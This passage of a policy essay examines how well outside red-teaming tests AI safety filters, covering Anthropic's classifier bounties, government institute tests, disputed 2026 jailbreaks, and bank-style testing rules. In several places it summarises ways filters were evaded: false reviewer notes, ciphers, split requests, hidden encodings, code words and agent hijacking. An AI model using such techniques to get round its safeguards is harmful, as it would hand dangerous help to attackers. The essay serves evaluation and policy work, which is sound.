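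The most robust model in the study, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 tries on all 100 tasks when weaker Gemini models ran the agents. When Gemini 4 Argon ran them itself, it withstood 150 tries on 87 tasks and the full 320 on only 66. The researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround the model, so the product customers use might do better. A report could accurately score this model at 100% or 66%, depending on the attacker and the number of tries. The agents tailored the attacks themselves, which also weakens Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

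### How many hours are enough?

Suppose expert testers would need an average of T hours of work to find a model's first universal jailbreak, and their chance of finding it in the next hour stays the same however long they have searched. A test lasting h hours can be divided into n short periods, each with a chance of success of about h/(nT). The chance of failing in all of them is (1 − h/(nT))^n, which approaches e^(−h/T) as the periods get shorter. The time to the first success therefore follows an exponential distribution.

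If T is 40 expert-hours, a 20-hour test misses the jailbreak with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. One tester working a 40-hour week would miss it 37% of the time. A 120-hour test, three times T, would miss it about 5% of the time.

The chance that the model is unsafe depends on both these percentages and how likely a jailbreak seemed before the test. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had such a jailbreak should lower that to about 38% after a clean 20-hour test, or to about 5% after a clean 120-hour test.

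Some evidence supports a constant chance of success. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from experiments in which people broke into computer systems. They divided an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase and an innovative phase. In the standard phase, the times between successful break-ins followed an exponential distribution. Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to be much rarer while attackers were still learning, and again when they had to invent new methods.

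Both of the other phases make the simple formula too optimistic for red-teaming. If testers spend the first 10 of their 20 hours learning how the system works and find nothing in that time, they have only 10 useful hours, and the chance of a miss rises from 61% to 78%. Later, a team that has used up its standard methods may gain little from another 100 hours unless it thinks of something new.

The chance of success can also rise during a test. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents against itself, they succeeded on 13 of the 100 tasks within 150 tries. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded on about 26 within 320 tries, but they succeeded on 34. Chance could explain part of the difference, but agents that share notes should improve over time. Stopping such a test early would miss the period when the agents succeed most often.

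T depends on the attacker's skill. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) presented an earlier model of computer intrusion, in which the expected time depended on the attacker's skill and the system's known weaknesses. If a less experienced red team has a T of 400 hours, its 120-hour test will miss the jailbreak 74% of the time. For a reader who can't tell which kind of team ran the test and thinks the two equally likely, the chance of a miss is about 40%.

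A tenfold difference in skill is plausible. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one dangerous subject. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (1.8%) were universal, compared with 231 of the expert's (46%).

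Access also changes T. Seeing a filter's scores, for example, shortens the search for an attack. If an attack depends on a feature the testers can't use, such as fine-tuning, they won't find it however many hours they have.

The formula also assumes that hours add up, so three people working 40 hours each equal one person working 120. If the three have the same training and try the same ideas, they duplicate much of one another's work. After a release, a large number of attackers can make up for modest individual skill. Suppose 500 people, each with a T of 400 hours, spend four hours each on the model. If they work independently, the probability that at least one of them finds the jailbreak is above 99%. A professional team that had 20 hours before the release probably missed it.

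Nobody knows T in advance. A team could estimate it from earlier models, but the estimate will be too low if the new safeguards are better. When a test finds nothing, testers can report the effort they spent as a lower bound. Timm and colleagues did this for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood all 1,500 combinations. They estimated with 95% confidence that someone using their methods would have to spend at least $14,200 per subject to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. This bound is more useful than "no universal jailbreaks found", provided readers notice that it applies only to those methods.

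### A checklist for adaptive testing

| Requirement | What the testers need | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | A description of each safeguard and how the safeguards work together | The developer |
| Feedback | Information on which safeguard stopped an attempt and how close the attempt came | The developer |
| Freedom of method | Permission to use automated search, their own software and any feature open to customers | The developer, through the contract and account limits |
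| Skill | People who have broken similar defences, and experts who can judge whether an answer is dangerous | The testing organisation, though the developer often selects it |
| Effort | Enough hours, queries and computing power to try several approaches and improve them | Both, since the developer sets dates and query limits and the testers assign staff |
| Retesting after fixes | The repaired version, and time to design new attacks on it | The developer |

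The developer controls four of the six and strongly influences the other two, so an independent firm with excellent staff can fall well short of the standard because of its contract alone.

A developer can easily explain its defences to testers, since it has already written most of this down. Nasr and colleagues urge companies to give human red-teamers full information about every defence in the system, which their own contestants didn't have. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a safeguard that fails once outsiders understand it was already weak, so fear of leaks is a poor reason to withhold the details.

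Feedback matters because an attacker improves by learning from failures. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, one Gemini model resisted on 73% of tasks when the attacking agents couldn't see its reasoning and on 61% when they could. With too little feedback, an automated attack may never begin to improve. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack on that defence in which every attempt scored zero in most set-ups, so the attack program had no basis for choosing which to develop. The paper does not present this as evidence of robustness, and a red team that gets only refusals for a week should be equally cautious.

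Giving a red team the developer's documents and filter scores makes up for some of the time it lacks, since attackers have months to discover what the team must learn in days. One objection is that real attackers don't get this information, so the test exaggerates the danger. Carlini and colleagues accept part of this, since they insist that an attack counts against a defence only if it stays within the conditions the defence was supposed to withstand. Testers can then repeat any successful attack from an ordinary customer's account, and the objection no longer applies if the attack still works.

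Testers sometimes limit their own methods. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adjust to the target's responses because running them at scale would have cost too much, though they acknowledged that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist common jailbreaks, but little evidence of how they would fare against an adaptive attacker.

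A fix is a new defence that nobody has attacked, so retesting it requires both variations on known attacks and new attacks, just as testing a model's final version does. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), telling a broad improvement from one that stops only particular attacks requires testing with attacks that were not used to build the defence and with attacks designed against it.

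## Have outside tests met the adaptive-attacker standard?

Some outside tests have come close to this standard, and in most of those the testers broke the safeguards. Developers usually give the fullest accounts, and they tend to report what the testers found and what access they had, but rarely how many hours the testers worked.

### A bounty and a public challenge for Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained from a written list of rules about what a model may and may not help with, have had an unusually long series of published tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model writes large numbers of permitted and forbidden examples from the rules. The researchers then use these examples to train one filter that reads users' requests and another that reads the replies. The second filter scores a reply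 as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

To test an early version, Anthropic ran a bounty through HackerOne. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 attempts and were blocked by the filters at least three times. Anthropic explained the system's design to participants and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got all ten answered. A model graded the answers, passing those with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

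Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants worked for about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six at the half-detail level. Those nine would count as universal jailbreaks under any definition that requires success on most requests. Sharma and colleagues argue that high scores often exaggerated how useful the answers were, because participants had padded the answers or reworded the questions into nearly harmless ones. No report answered more than five questions when the answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's.

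One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the fault lay outside the filter. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product. The researchers then built a lighter version covering chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the model without filters. No single technique got all ten test questions answered, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the filters would also stop universal jailbreaks.

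Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a public challenge held from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could try to get eight questions about chemical weapons past the filters. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline. The other two combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The difference affected the prizes, but a criminal who wanted the eight answers could get them just as well with several jailbreaks as with one.

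The usual figures for the challenge, 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, include only people who got past at least one question. In total, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on it. The larger total makes the filters look stronger, but many of the additional people probably had little jailbreaking experience.

### What government testers found in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had much deeper access to the same family of filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary tests of several versions, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of the filters, models with protection ranging from none to full, details of the safeguards' design, a record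 of known weaknesses, and the filters' scores. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch every day.

The testers fooled early filters with notes in the prompt, such as a false claim that a person had already reviewed the request. They disguised other requests with ciphers or split them into pieces scattered through harmless text. One universal jailbreak hid the conversation in an encoding that the filters missed, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response instead of just blocking that attack. The testers also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account in September.

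According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, the British testers began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. They continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. They had prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts and built special configurations to follow up their results.

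The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The company fixed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. The testers then attacked the new versions, and the two teams met about once a week. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished. This implies that the experts could still find universal attacks in the later rounds.

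CAISI's team instead tested the security of ChatGPT Agent itself. The team used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After more analysis, the team combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but it doesn't mention in its account anyone trying to break the fix.

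The institutes have published much less about this work. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST, which houses CAISI, does the same. The institutes presumably accept the companies' descriptions, since they recommend those posts. But neither notice gives the number of testers, the hours they worked or the attacks that failed, so outsiders can't calculate how much effort a typical jailbreak took.

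### Did deeper access make the difference?

Both companies attribute much of what the institutes found to the access they had. Anthropic explains that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences, using the filters' scores as a guide. OpenAI writes that some of the failures testers found would have been much harder for malicious users to discover without the same access and expertise.

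Some of the weaknesses didn't require inside access, though. The winners of Anthropic's public challenge also used ciphers and prompt injections, with access only to the demonstration and its automatic grader. The government testers could probably have found similar attacks from outside, but more slowly. In OpenAI's case, access to the whole product was one of the most useful conditions. The British testers found configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering OpenAI's moderation system, and a test of the model alone would have missed them.

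The evidence for repeated rounds is better. If CAISI's team had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported two flaws that looked harmless. The program that improved jailbreaks needed an earlier, weaker jailbreak to start from. The British institute had to attack OpenAI's safeguards again after the repairs to judge that they had become stronger.

Experts can also break safeguards with very little access. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the attack program received was whether the filters had blocked each input. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to beat Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also worked against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. A developer therefore can't assume that hiding its filters' scores and design will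 keep them safe.

### Later versions of the filters

Anthropic kept changing its filters and paying people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports on four versions, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

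| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after an average of 27 hours |
| One filter that reads the request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| The final version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | None |

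The first redesign addressed attacks that split a request into pieces or made the model use harmless-sounding code words for chemicals. A filter that processed only the reply couldn't link the code words to the chemicals. The government testers had found similar attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for testing various versions.

Some of these disguises also make the model's answers worse. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. A tester who reports a successful jailbreak should therefore check that the answers are still correct, since a garbled recipe is much less dangerous than an accurate one. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could design another that does less damage to the answers.

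Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the absence of a universal jailbreak as a first for Anthropic's approach and as proof that developers can harden their defences. But Anthropic had also reported no universal jailbreak from its original bounty, days before participants found one in the public challenge.

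The result could also be due to luck. If the final version had been as weak as the oldest of the four, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. The final version is probably stronger, but the bounty alone doesn't establish that.

A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks, as it did with the third version. Participants made 569,000 attempts on it, nearly three times as many as on the final version, and found none. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty's results alone would have been misleading about that version, and they could be misleading about the final one for the same reason.

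### What a prize contest can miss

A prize contest tests whether a varied group of people can beat a fixed target before a deadline for the prize offered. It brings in ideas that a small team might never have. In some ways, Anthropic's public challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether the model's answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

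The pay was low for skilled work. The first bounty paid about $92,000, or roughly $20 for each estimated hour, and the challenge paid about $15 an hour. Anthropic didn't announce prizes for the challenge until its third day. Experienced security consultants can usually earn far more than these rates, so some of the best attackers may not have taken part or may have given up early. Others may have found a jailbreak and not reported it, and the results wouldn't include them.

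The rules also affect how hard participants try. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the first bounty earned their reward as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic later added 5% to the reward for each extra answer that was at least three-quarters as detailed. It also gave participants sample questions and marking criteria, which improved their submissions.

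Finally, the organiser picks the questions. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports contained a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A developer that chose ten questions like the hardest one would get a much better result from the same filters. Sharma and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

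### How long the UK institute's experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. For the earlier model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack. The later model required a new attack that took more than seven hours of expert work, which the institute describes as about 40 times the effort.

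The later model was probably harder to break. If an expert's chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, two equally secure models would produce a gap this large in the later one's favour only about 2% of the time. But there was only one search on each model, so on the same assumption the later model could be anything from barely harder to more than a thousand times harder to break. The assumption also fits the first search poorly, because the expert used an attack that someone else had already invented.

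The comparison also does not describe AI models in general. The institute found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that safeguards outside biology were often much weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, puts the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that the developer's investment in safeguards mattered most.

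A longer search for a jailbreak demands more effort from the first attacker and could give the developer time to notice the attempts and ban the account. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But a longer search does much less to stop a second attacker, who may be able to copy a published jailbreak in minutes. Seven hours is also only about one working day, and a determined group could easily spend that long.

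As of late October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's blog listed no second Trends Report and no newer comparison of this kind. The more recent times come from tests of how individual models handle requests for help with cyberattacks, so they can't show whether biological safeguards have kept improving.

### Outside tests of 2026 models

In April 2026 the British institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including those spread over several turns with the model acting as an agent. OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem had prevented the institute from checking the final version. The test therefore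 didn't establish whether the updates stopped the jailbreak.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June with filters against dangerous cyber requests. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, reported Anthropic's claim that participants in an outside bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing before launch. CNAS, citing the model's system card, reports that the British institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and, within days, extended it to longer tasks done by AI agents.

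CNAS doesn't specify whether the institute's jailbreak was universal, and the two groups may have attacked different versions. Still, if the bounty's participants had needed an average of 330 hours or less to find a universal jailbreak, 1,000 hours would have given them about a 95% chance of finding one. The institute's quick success suggests that it had far better skill or access, or that the two tests defined success very differently.

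Uninvited attackers targeted Fable 5 soon after its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one hacker's claim to have broken the safeguards, which Anthropic said was not a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke the model too, and CNAS links those reports to the export-control order that took it off the market. Anthropic called the problem a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" backed only by "verbal evidence". The administration vouched for the partner that had reported it, and the public had no way to judge which side was right.

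When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the harms its cyber filters were and weren't designed to block, along with a draft five-level scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The list should help with disputes like these, because a hacker and a developer can at least check whether the filters were supposed to stop a particular answer. SecurityBrief UK reports that the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a practical attack and how easily others could discover it.

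Anthropic wrote in its system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because it allows for less serious ones. If a jailbreak gets a lower rating when only specialists can find it, the rating could also understate what the best testers discover, since their methods may be available to far more people a year later.

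Outside testers attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its release. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor, the British institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch. It developed some of them within hours, with extensive "grey-box" access, meaning that testers have some but not all inside information about the system. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. If it did this after each round, the testers' continued success suggests that the fixes stopped particular attacks but left others open.

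In the same system card, OpenAI argues that one harmful biological answer is less worrying than it might seem, because a malicious user would probably need repeated help and would run into refusals and bans. That is reasonable for a prompt that happens to work once, but a universal jailbreak gets around most refusals, so the defence then depends heavily on bans. Testers should therefore develop attacks with bans switched off, as in OpenAI's 2025 tests, and then repeat them from an ordinary account to see how long the account lasts before it is banned.

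For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports internal and external jailbreak testing, reruns of jailbreaks from earlier tests, and new automated attacks by its own systems. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against the attacks in the set, but unlike the British institute's figures, it doesn't measure how long an expert would need to invent a new jailbreak.

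### Can a test be adaptive without being independent?

Anthropic's bounties show that a test can meet the adaptive-attacker standard even when the company controls it. Anthropic chose the participants in the first bounty, wrote the questions, set the rewards, ran the grader and published the results. The participants still designed attacks for the specific filters they faced, and in the later bounties they found universal jailbreaks in two of the four versions. Those findings are credible despite Anthropic's control, because a company has little reason to invent failures in its own product.

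A test can be fairly independent without being adaptive. In its leaderboard tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. The British institute, working with OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round. Both results could be right, because FAR.AI may have tested a repaired version. But a reader who trusted the leaderboard because OpenAI hadn't arranged it would have been too confident in the model. FAR.AI also has some ties to developers, having tested versions of Anthropic's filters.

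The main objection is that adaptive testing might make independence unnecessary. That is nearly true when testers break the safeguards, since anyone with access can repeat the attack, but much less true when they fail. If the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 had produced nothing, readers would have needed to know how OpenAI chose the requests and whether it had withheld anything useful.

Getting both qualities at once is hard in practice, because the testers with the deepest access have mostly depended on developers' goodwill for it. The British institute's automated attack of February 2026 is a partial exception, since the method itself needed no inside information.

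The table compares the main cases. "Undisclosed" means the detail is missing from both the companies' September 2025 posts and the institutes' notices about them.

| Test | Knowledge and feedback | Skill and effort | Attacks on repaired versions | Against the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier bounty | System design; pass or fail for each answer | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours | Automated prompts on a lighter version | Partly met, on filters too strict to use |
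| Public challenge, February 2025 | Immediate grading | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Later bounties | Partly met, with no repairs during the week |
| Later classifier bounties | Sample questions and marking criteria | 1,736 hours on the final version | Yes, over four versions | Mostly met, but experts found attacks that the bounty missed |
| Both institutes with Anthropic, 2025 | Design details, filter scores and unprotected models | Government experts; hours undisclosed | Yes; number of rounds undisclosed | Close |
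| UK institute with OpenAI, 2025 | Prototypes, monitors' reasoning and helpful-only models | Government experts; hours undisclosed | Yes, between May and August | Close |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access to learn the design | Government experts; hours undisclosed | Undisclosed | Strong attack, but no sign of a retest |
| UK institute on GPT-5.5, 2026 | Requests supplied by OpenAI | Six hours to a universal jailbreak | Final version not verified | Not met on retesting |
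| UK institute on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Not given by CNAS | Hours for single exchanges, days for agents | Not given by CNAS | Strong attack; the rest is uncertain |
| UK institute on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Extensive grey-box access | Some universal jailbreaks within hours | Several rounds up to launch | Close |

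## How could rules secure independent and adaptive testing?

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires large banks and other important financial firms to undergo red-teaming at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. DORA's term for this is threat-led penetration testing, because the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each firm.

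The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. It follows TIBER-EU, an older scheme for test attacks on banks' live systems. The current version of that scheme is the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), published by the European Central Bank (ECB). In a separate guide, the ECB (2025) notes that only DORA and the Commission's technical standards are legally binding.

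### How a bank's test works

A public authority (the ECB, for the most significant banks) tells a bank that it must hold a test. The bank appoints a small control team from its own staff to manage the test in secret. The employees who defend its systems, known as the blue team, aren't supposed to know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

Within six months of the notice, the bank must submit a scope document that lists the critical functions testers will attack, such as payments. The control team draws up the list, and the bank's management body approves it. The authority must approve it too, which makes it harder for a bank to leave out an important system that it knows is weak.

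An outside threat intelligence firm then typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. It proposes scenarios, and the leader of the control team selects at least three, no more than one of which can be speculative. The bank can't assign this research to its own staff, even if it uses them as testers. The authority approves the firm's report and, later, the testers' plan of attack.

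The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to reach agreed targets, called flags, inside the bank's live systems. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Without leg-ups, the testers could spend the whole period on a strong outer defence and never test the inner ones. If the blue team notices the attack, the control team must propose a way to continue without revealing the test.

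After the attack, the testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team writes its own report and the two sides replay the attack together. The bank then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan, which gives the root cause of each weakness, who will fix it and the risk of not fixing it. Finally, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules, but not that the bank is secure.

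A bank that used all the time allowed would take about 60 weeks to get from the first notice to the repair plan, not counting the authority's own delays.

### Who may test a bank

The bank picks its testers, but before hiring them it must send the authority evidence that they qualify, and the authority can stop it from hiring them. Under the Commission's regulation, an external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and two more testers with at least two years each. The testers must supply five references from earlier assignments. These criteria favour people who have attacked real systems, whereas a doctorate can be enough to qualify under the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

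A firm can use internal testers if the authority agrees. The team must have at least three members, all employed by the firm for the previous 12 months, and the firm needs a policy on their conflicts of interest. Every third test must use external testers, and a mixed team counts as internal. A firm that tests every three years could therefore go nine years between fully external tests.

The regulation does less about testers' financial incentives. It does not require testers to be assigned and paid centrally, as auditors were in the Gujarat experiment, so they may still hope that the bank will hire them again. The main protection is the authority's test managers, who take part in every phase and get a progress report at least once a week, so testers who stopped trying in week five would have to hide it from them for seven weeks.

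### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference is speed. Banks also change their systems, but they don't replace a whole payment system as often as leading AI laboratories release models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of about two months between leading laboratories' model releases, so a 12-week attack on each model would still be running when the next one came out.

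Banks also test systems that are already in use, while testing a model is most valuable before its release. A bank has strong reasons of its own to find weaknesses, since it stands to lose money and customers. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the developer.

Bank tests also have clearer targets than AI tests. Testers have either reached the agreed database or they haven't, but experts can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer would help a terrorist. DORA also bars testers from disclosing their results without authorisation. This secrecy is tolerable for banks because supervisors read the results and can act on them. In AI, officials often have less power over a release, so the public has more need to know what testers found.

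Other parts of the procedure would transfer well. Leg-ups serve the same purpose as giving red-teamers a filter's scores or a model without safeguards. A developer could also keep a test secret from the staff who monitor accounts, to learn how quickly they would notice and ban a real attacker.

The minimum attack time could also transfer, if it applied only to major new models and not to every update. Twelve weeks is 60 business days, three times the Code's figure. Suppose three testers work full time and would need a combined 400 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. If their chance of success per hour stays constant, they would miss it about 30% of the time in 20 business days and about 3% in 12 weeks.

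### AEF-1: terms for evaluators to insist on

Proposals for AI have mostly come from evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, the standard mentioned earlier. AEF-1 dates from December 2025, and Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the Forum has twelve member organisations.

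SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to write AEF-1 and has published how it applies the standard:

- Independence: its funding never depends on the result, it discloses whether it took any, and no developer may control its research.
- Access: it asks for a version close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was inadequate, its public report says so.
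- Disclosure: developers see the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

These terms are much better than giving the developer a right to approve the text. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

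The rules on conflicts of interest also have gaps. Under AEF-1, people who own shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should not evaluate it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who gets an offer of four times his salary from the company he is evaluating. He also points out that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that a developer can influence a report by controlling access to future models.

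A rule would deal with his imagined case if it required evaluators to disclose job offers and to wait a year before accepting one from a company they tested. Future access is harder to secure, because only a law or a long-term agreement could guarantee it.

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter says these evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. It also asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and let them reveal where they disagree. That would be useful in red-teaming, because one team's failure to find a jailbreak means much less if another team found one.

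### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including how it uses models internally and protects them from theft. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

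Their four AI Assurance Levels show how much an auditor had to take on trust. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and they recommend that all frontier developers start there. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company.

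The proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance, which could include a model's internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

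Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. If a developer loosened its filters in October, a clean red-team result from September would no longer count.

The levels measure confidence in an audit, not the strength of an attack. An auditor with excellent access to a company's records could still employ mediocre jailbreakers, so a red-team report would need to state the hours spent and the methods used as well as the level. No law described here requires an audit at any of these levels, though the evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 seem to be moving towards AAL-2.

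### Laws to license evaluators

American legislators have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation, which is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the laws and bills as of October 2026. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in the outcome.

| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
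|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods; developers needn't hire one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot with up to five approved bodies; verified companies can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by competent and financially independent auditors |
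| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | A study of whether such bodies would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence, which the state can revoke if independence is compromised or methods become obsolete |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits twice a year by bodies that CAISI licenses; overrides some state laws |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessment every six months for very large developers, by bodies licensed through the Commerce Department |

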